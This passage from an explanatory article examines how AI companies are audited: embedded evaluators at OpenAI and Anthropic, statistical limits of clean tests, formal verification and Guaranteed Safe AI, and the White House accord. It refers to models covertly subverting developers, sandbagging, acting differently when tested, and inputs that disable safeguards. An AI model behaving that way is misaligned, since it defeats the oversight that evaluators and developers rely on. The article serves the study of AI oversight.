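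METR proposes investigating such incidents by examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Most of this evidence has to come from the company, and Tom's Guide notes that companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and what reaches the public.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced longer assessments by four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can sample versions of the model saved during training, transcripts from training and tests, and OpenAI's monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within that run and can conduct experiments to provoke bad behaviour.

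Another evaluator, Apollo Research, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which OpenAI calls subversion. OpenAI makes four claims for Apollo to check:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Internal use leaves a finite record, so Apollo could in principle search all of it, though it might miss a well-hidden attempt. The strength of the claim about tests depends on how thoroughly the testers looked. An attack on the handwritten "eight" in the first section failed, but an exhaustive search still found an error. Nobody can search exhaustively through everything a frontier model might read. The fourth claim concerns events that may never have happened,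 so Apollo would have to create examples and see whether the monitors catch them.

### What a thousand clean tests establish

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 test cases independently from a fixed distribution, and the model fails none of them. If its true failure rate on that distribution is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.003. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For n tests without a failure, the upper limit is close to 3/n, so 10,000 clean tests lower it to 0.03%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean tests.

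The 95% applies to a single attempt. A model that fails 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. If the company can submit the same model ten times, with fresh tests each time, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 40%.

The tests also have to be independent. A thousand prompts written from twenty templates may amount to little more than twenty tests. Similarly, if a thousand copies of an agent can exchange messages during a test, an idea can spread from one to all the others, so an auditor can't count them as a thousand separate trials.

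Even a sound estimate of a model's failure rate applies only to the distribution from which the test cases were drawn. Suppose 1% of the test cases are requests to manage a computer network, and the model fails on 30% of those requests and never fails elsewhere. Its overall failure rate would be 0.3%, but a customer who used it for network management half the time would see it fail in 15% of cases. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results meaningful outside the specific settings of the test.

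Random tests also provide almost no information about the worst input. A single sentence that disables a model's safeguards might never come up in a billion random tests, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and publish it. Red-teaming is a better way to look for such inputs, but red-teamers don't sample at random, so auditors can't estimate a failure rate from a search that finds nothing. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at AAL-2 to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

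A proof covers every input in its range, including the worst case, and stays valid no matter how often each input occurs. It provides no evidence about inputs outside that range. Existing proofs about transformers cover tiny ranges around individual prompts, so almost no real conversation would fall within one. For a frontier model, 1,000 well-chosen tests are currently far more useful to a user than any available proof.

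### The case for Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to change this. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. Producing one takes three components:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
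- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

AuditAI needs no world model because its specifications concern only the classifier's inputs and outputs, whereas a requirement such as "the tank never overflows" concerns events outside the computer. Suppose an AI system controls the water flowing into a tank 10 metres deep. Each minute the system can add up to 1 metre of water, while the drain removes between 0.3 and 0.6 metres. A simple program shuts the inlet whenever the level is above 9.3 metres.

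The proof has two cases. If the level is at most 9.3, then a minute later it is at most 9.3 + 1 − 0.3 = 10. If the level is above 9.3, the inlet is shut and the level falls. The tank therefore never overflows, whatever the AI system does with the inlet, and nobody has to analyse the system's weights. This approach could make proofs feasible for systems whose networks are far too large for today's verifiers.

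But the guarantee depends on the drain working. If leaves block it and it removes only 0.1 metres a minute, the level can reach 10.2 metres. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. They also accept a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation in place of an absolute guarantee. If the drain is the only thing that can go wrong and has at most a 0.1% chance of blocking in a year, the chance of an overflow that year is also at most 0.1%.

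### Objections and replies

Critics of the world model object that nobody can build one for the dangers that matter most. Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to get. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that scientists don't know what about 40% of human RNA does, and that the modelling some proposals require is far beyond the state of the art.

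Dalrymple and colleagues partly address this in their definition, which does not require a complete world model. The right level of detail depends on the specification and how the system is used. A model of the tank needs limits on the flow of water but no chemistry. A conservative model can also use a range in place of an unknown quantity.

This works for the tank but probably not for biology. The wider the ranges, the less a verifier can prove, as with interval bounds on a network. If a world model has to allow that any unfamiliar molecule might be poisonous, the verifier will reject every new medicine along with every new poison, so no drug company could use the system even though its guarantee would be sound.

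The specification is also hard to write, because "the model never helps anyone build a weapon" isn't a formula like "the water stays below 10 metres". The same chemistry lesson may help a student or a poisoner. A company could train a classifier to recognise dangerous answers and prove that the model never gives an answer the classifier rejects. The proof would then be subject to every mistake the classifier makes, just as AuditAI's specifications depend on its generative model.

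Supporters of formal methods also argue that their slow adoption so far doesn't predict their future use well. They expect more proofs to become possible as AI systems get better at mathematics, and worth the effort as threats grow. Philipp's AI agents wrote proof checkers and proved them sound, which supports the claim that more proofs will become possible, although most reviewers found fault with one of the specifications. When proofs take less work, it is easier to establish that a system meets a specification, but someone still has to get the specification right.

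The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the proposal through its Safeguarded AI programme. Separately, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes agents that would learn a world model from experience and build a simpler, symbolic version for a verifier to analyse. It cites earlier results in which learned world models had a measurable error and agents could improve their behaviour with a safety guarantee, but it presents combining them as a goal for future research. If the error is estimated from samples of the agent's experience, the guarantee is again statistical and may not hold when the environment changes.

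The critics have the stronger case where the specification is "do no harm" and the world model has to include human biology or society, but the supporters have a good case for narrow safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes and virtual machines. "No data leaves this network" is much easier to write as a formula than "the model is harmless", and it applies to conventional software, where formal verification is far more mature. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly favours formally verified software, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on the safety of AI systems themselves.

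### Legal duties and the White House accord

AI companies' current duties concern testing and inspection. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a guide to complying with the AI Act. According to Fortune, companies whose models could pose systemic risks are expected under the code to give outside evaluators free access for testing.

In the United States, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.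 The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

Under the White House's AI accord, an outside auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company with weak controls can pass such an audit if they work as intended. The accord doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

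### The pledges on embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the pledge on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised similar access. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as its partner. Accenture's evaluators will have access "comparable to an employee's", so they can follow training, observe decisions and talk to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

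Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long term. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. They wrote that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture doesn't meet this condition because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide reports. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding.

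OpenAI signed its four agreements in November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents them as support for its commitments under the accord. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

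He also argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo has a team of six for four months. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale as saying that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

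Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal or a refusal to confirm limits its conclusions.

On the scale of Brundage and colleagues, these assessments are close to AAL-2 in length and technical access, but closer to AAL-1 in their dependence on what the company is willing to confirm. Interviews are also less useful if staff are afraid to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

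Neither the accord nor the published terms of these pledges calls for a formal proof. An evaluator with access to the weights could still attempt one, and a company could offer a proof about its sandbox or logging software as part of its evidence.
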